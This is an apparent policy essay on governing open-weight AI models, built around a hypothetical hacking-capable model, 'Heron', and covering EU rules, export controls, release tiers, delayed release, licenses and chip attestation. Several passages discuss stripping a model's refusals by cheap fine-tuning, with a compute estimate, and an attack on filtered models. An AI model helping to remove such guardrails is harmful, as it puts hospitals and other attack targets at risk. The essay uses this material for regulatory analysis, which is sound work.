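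The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though a developer can try to show otherwise. Heron's training took five times that many. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

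These duties are harder to carry out for published weights, because the developer may never hear of an incident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice acknowledges this problem and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users. Heron's developer could publish the weights without anyone's approval, but it would need to explain convincingly how it had reduced the hacking risk, and a statement that the model usually refuses wouldn't be enough.

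Someone who removes the refusals probably has no duties under these rules. The Commission's guidelines treat a person who modifies a model as a new developer only if the change is significant, and they suggest drawing the line at a third of the computing used for the original training. For Heron, that is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so if Heron uses 100 billion of its weights for each token, fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens would take:

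*6 × 10^11 × (3 × 10^8) = 1.8 × 10^20 operations*

The limit is more than 90,000 times higher. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous changes are among those that need the fewest resources. Lowering the limit would help against companies that sell models without guardrails, but it would also burden every small business that adapts a model to its own paperwork. Anyone uploading a model without guardrails anonymously would probably ignore the new limit.

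### What export controls can reach

Export controls work by stopping something at a border or punishing whoever sent it across. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that they can still work after a developer has lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints, the places where a government can block a transfer.

Before publication, only the developer has authorized copies of the weights. A government can forbid the developer to export them and punish it for disobeying. A rule issued by the Biden administration in January 2025 required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post (not the 2026 paper of the same name), points out that the rule didn't cover published weights. A developer could therefore have avoided the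 license by publishing the weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 but didn't move to rescind it formally until November 2026.

The government's legal authority to control access to a closed model is less certain. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable and Mythos. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay on that order, the export rules don't treat "theoretical or potential access" to a technology as a release of it. The rules also distinguish source code, which people can read, from the finished program, which a foreigner in the United States may use without this counting as an export. A customer who queries Fable doesn't even receive the finished program.

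The government's best reply may be that a foreign company could copy some of Fable's abilities through distillation. Lawfare, a website on national security law, suggests another argument, that an answer explaining how to carry out a cyberattack could itself count as controlled technology. Both arguments justify limits on suspicious customers or dangerous answers better than they justify a ban on all foreigners.

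Once a model's weights are published, a government can't stop their spread by stopping one owner or checking goods at a border. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, because inspectors track goods by serial number. That is too strong for a closed model on one company's servers, but about right for published weights. The US government can still order American hosting sites to delete the file, order cloud companies not to run it, and control AI chips.

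On 15 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on foreign companies that rent the computing power of advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had previously advised that selling computing power wasn't an export. The new rule also puts duties on foreign data center operators. It hadn't taken effect by 18 November, and a court may still have to decide whether the department had the authority to issue it.

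Such a rule could make it harder for a Chinese company to run 10,000 copies of Heron, but it would do little to stop a criminal who needs only one copy and owns or can rent 16 chips.

### Five ways to decide

Several proposals would replace the developer's judgment with a rule. They differ mainly in what triggers a restriction and who decides whether it applies.

| Proposal | What triggers a restriction | Who judges | What happens to Heron |
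|---|---|---|---|
| Release tiers | Dangerous abilities without proven safeguards | Independent evaluators, backed by a government | The weights stay private, and vetted users get access |
| The same mandatory tests for open and closed models | Failing a required test | A government program | The government bans the open release, but a guarded service may pass |
| Delayed release | A strong new ability | The developer or a regulator | The developer publishes the weights some months later |
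| Antitrust protection for scheduled releases | Failing an independent evaluation | Outside evaluators | The developer publishes a safer model instead |
| Licenses that bind users | A user breaks the terms | The courts, if the developer sues | The developer publishes now and forbids attacks |

**Release tiers.** Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations, point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They want developers to publish a model's weights only with credible evidence that its risks can be managed. Safety institutes and other experts would set the thresholds, and governments would enforce them. As safeguards and society's defenses improved, developers could publish more capable models.

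Toh and Jain propose a more detailed version with three tiers. Models for learning would have open weights, models for research could be open or restricted, and nobody could download the most advanced models. An evaluation body would score each model on its abilities, autonomy, fields of use, and purpose and safety record, and the highest score would decide its tier. Heron might be only average in general ability, but a model that can carry out a long attack with little supervision would go into the top tier for its autonomy alone.

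This approach restricts models according to how dangerous they are and leaves harmless ones unrestricted. But the evaluators would have to judge abilities that nobody has yet found a way to bring out. They would also have a lot of power, because a government that controlled them could put a rival's model in the top tier and a friend's in the middle one. Published criteria and appeals to a court would make such favoritism harder.

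MacCarthy wants Congress to require risk assessments of all highly capable models, open or closed, and to ban those that fail. He doesn't think a developer's business decision to publish a model's weights should exempt the model from testing. He also rejects the argument that testing open models is pointless because users can remove their guardrails, since people can sometimes remove a closed model's guardrails too.

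That reply overlooks that people can remove an open model's guardrails. If examiners test Heron with its guardrails on, it may pass both as a closed service and as an open model, but only the closed service will still have its filters a week later. The law should therefore hold both to the same standard of harm and test each in the form attackers can use. For published weights, that means testing a version without refusals. OpenAI tested gpt-oss roughly this way, but it judged the results itself.

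A ban on publishing weights may also raise a constitutional problem in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. American courts have generally required officials who license speech to follow clear standards, decide quickly and accept prompt review by a judge. Those protections would be useful even if weights are not speech, because they limit an official's power to delay a model for political reasons.

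A developer could delay release, keeping Heron closed while defenders use it and publishing the weights later. Z.ai did this briefly with GLM-5.3. Suppose Heron finds a set of flaws, and owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable computers every 60 days. One in eight would still be vulnerable after 180 days, and one in 64 after 360 days.

A long delay therefore looks much better than a short one, but only if nobody else publishes a similar model first. If a competitor publishes one after five months, about 18% of the computers are still vulnerable, and Heron's developer gains little by waiting longer. A rule could set a minimum delay and let an independent body extend it when repairs are slow. Delay is much less useful against biological threats, where no update can protect everyone within a year. A delay also lengthens the time in which the developer has the model to itself.

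**Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases.** American AI companies have asked Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, so that they can work together against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute would give this protection only to companies that promise to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Companies could then plan around American models instead of Chinese ones. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models made up 36.5%.

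If Heron failed its evaluation, the developer would still have to publish something. It could train a version with much less knowledge of hacking, or publish an older model. The think tank admits that only a narrow range of models may be strong enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that they help competitors copy the developer's best work. If no model met all three conditions, evaluators would be under pressure to pass a risky one to keep to the schedule.

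The exchange would help against dependence on one supplier, but it could also weaken competition, which is partly why leading developers are a check on each other. The protection would have to be limited to security, or companies could use their meetings to agree on prices or on whom to refuse. The exchange also wouldn't bind a developer that didn't want the protection.

**Licenses that bind users.** Heron's developer could publish the weights now under a license that forbids using them for attacks. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. It found that 85% had an explicit license, but only 21.2% referred to an acceptable-use policy. About 61% used standard permissive licenses, which let people do almost anything with the model.

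If a developer adds a list of forbidden uses to such a license, the two conflict, and a court might follow the license. American courts are also skeptical of terms that a user never clearly accepted, such as those behind a link. Even a well-written license may be weak, because it usually relies on copyright, and weights may not qualify for copyright if no human wrote them. The developer also usually can't see what people do with their copies. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's models, which the Chinese military allegedly used although the license prohibited it.

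Chae and colleagues recommend licenses written for open-weight models that include acceptable-use rules and come with standard safety information. These licenses would be most useful against companies with something to lose in a lawsuit. For example, a license could require any business that hosts Heron to keep filters on and investigate complaints, and the developer could sue a business that didn't. A license would do little to deter someone who already plans to extort money from a hospital.

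### Would restrictions push users elsewhere?

The main objection to all but the last of these proposals is that people who can't get Heron will use something else. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and developers outside Western law. Regulators would then know less about how people use AI. The paper also predicts that poorer countries would suffer most, since many can't train a leading model and would have to rent one.

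The paper supports this with evidence from other restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organizations had banned. These cases show that some people evade rules, but not how many obey them. The seized chips were also a small part of the market.

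In June 2026, the day after the US government cut off foreign access to Fable and Mythos, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model without borders, Lawfare reports. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* links American nervousness about open models to ground lost to China. But Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 long before the cutoff, so the episode shows that foreign users had an alternative, but not that the cutoff created it.

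People were also moving to Chinese models without any American ban. The Manhattan Institute reports that models from Chinese developers handled more than 45% of weekly traffic by April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models had accounted for 1.2% in late 2024. The think tank attributes their success largely to price. A restriction might speed up this shift, but lifting it wouldn't bring those users back.

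MacCarthy thinks a ban would work better than the objection assumes. Most people get weights from a large hosting site or run them through a large cloud company, and American law can reach both. A banned model would still circulate underground, but he expects that it wouldn't appeal to ordinary businesses and users. He compares this to gun control, which can improve safety even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison is imperfect because a smuggler has to move each gun, while one person can copy Heron for thousands of others. A ban would therefore work much better before a model is first published than after.

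How much displacement weakens a restriction depends on how good the substitute is. In the earlier example of 1,000 criminals attacking hospitals, Heron raised their success rate from 2% to 3%, at a cost of $2 million per success. Now suppose the government stops Heron's publication, 70% of the criminals switch to a foreign model that gives them a 2.8% success rate, and the rest keep their old tools. The average success rate is:

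*0.7 × 2.8% + 0.3 × 2% = 2.56%*

The restriction would still reduce yearly damage from $60 million to $51.2 million, but that $8.8 million reduction is less than half of what it would have been without the foreign model. If the foreign model were as good as Heron and every criminal used it, the restriction would prevent no damage and would only take Heron away from defenders.

The objection to holding back a model is therefore strong if people can already download one that is equally capable, but weak if the model is well ahead. China's draft weakens the objection further, because criminals will have fewer good substitutes if Beijing bans exports of its best hacking models while Washington restricts American ones. MacCarthy wants the two governments to agree on limits, and suggests that the United States require safety tests for any model sold there, which would give Chinese developers a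 reason to take part.

### Controls in the chips

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes letting people publish weights and moving the controls into the hardware that runs the models. A chip could use a built-in secret key to sign a record of the work it does. This process, called attestation, would let an inspector confirm, for instance, that a data center hadn't carried out a large unreported training run. Chips could also limit how much computing people use for unverified work. The paper recommends that an international body oversee these controls, with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

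Inspecting how chips are used is a promising check on large operations, and one that no release rule offers. A government or company that wanted 10,000 copies of Heron for surveillance would need thousands of chips, and an inspector could ask what the chips were for. An army preparing a coup might find it hard to hide its use of chips.

Controls built into new chips would do much less to stop small operations than large ones. The attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two chips, so a computing limit low enough to stop it would also stop ordinary research. Older chips don't have the new controls and will keep working for years, and smaller models can run on laptops.

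Recognizing a dangerous model is also difficult. Chips could accept only files on an approved list, but then nobody could run a modified model without permission, and Heron's weights would not really be open. If chips accepted unknown files, they would also accept a version of Heron with its guardrails removed, because fine-tuning changes the weights so that the file no longer matches the original. If chips checked what a model was doing instead of its file, they would have to distinguish an attack on a hospital from the hospital's own security test, which uses many of the same commands.

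The body that ran such a system would itself be powerful. If it could remotely stop chips from running a stolen copy of Heron, it could also stop a newspaper or an opposition party from running a legal one. According to the paper, attestation has to protect civil liberties. One way would be to limit the system to reporting very large uses of computing power, with no ability to read people's requests or shut down their machines. The system would lose most of its usefulness against criminals, but it would still help detect a government or company running unguarded models on a huge scale.
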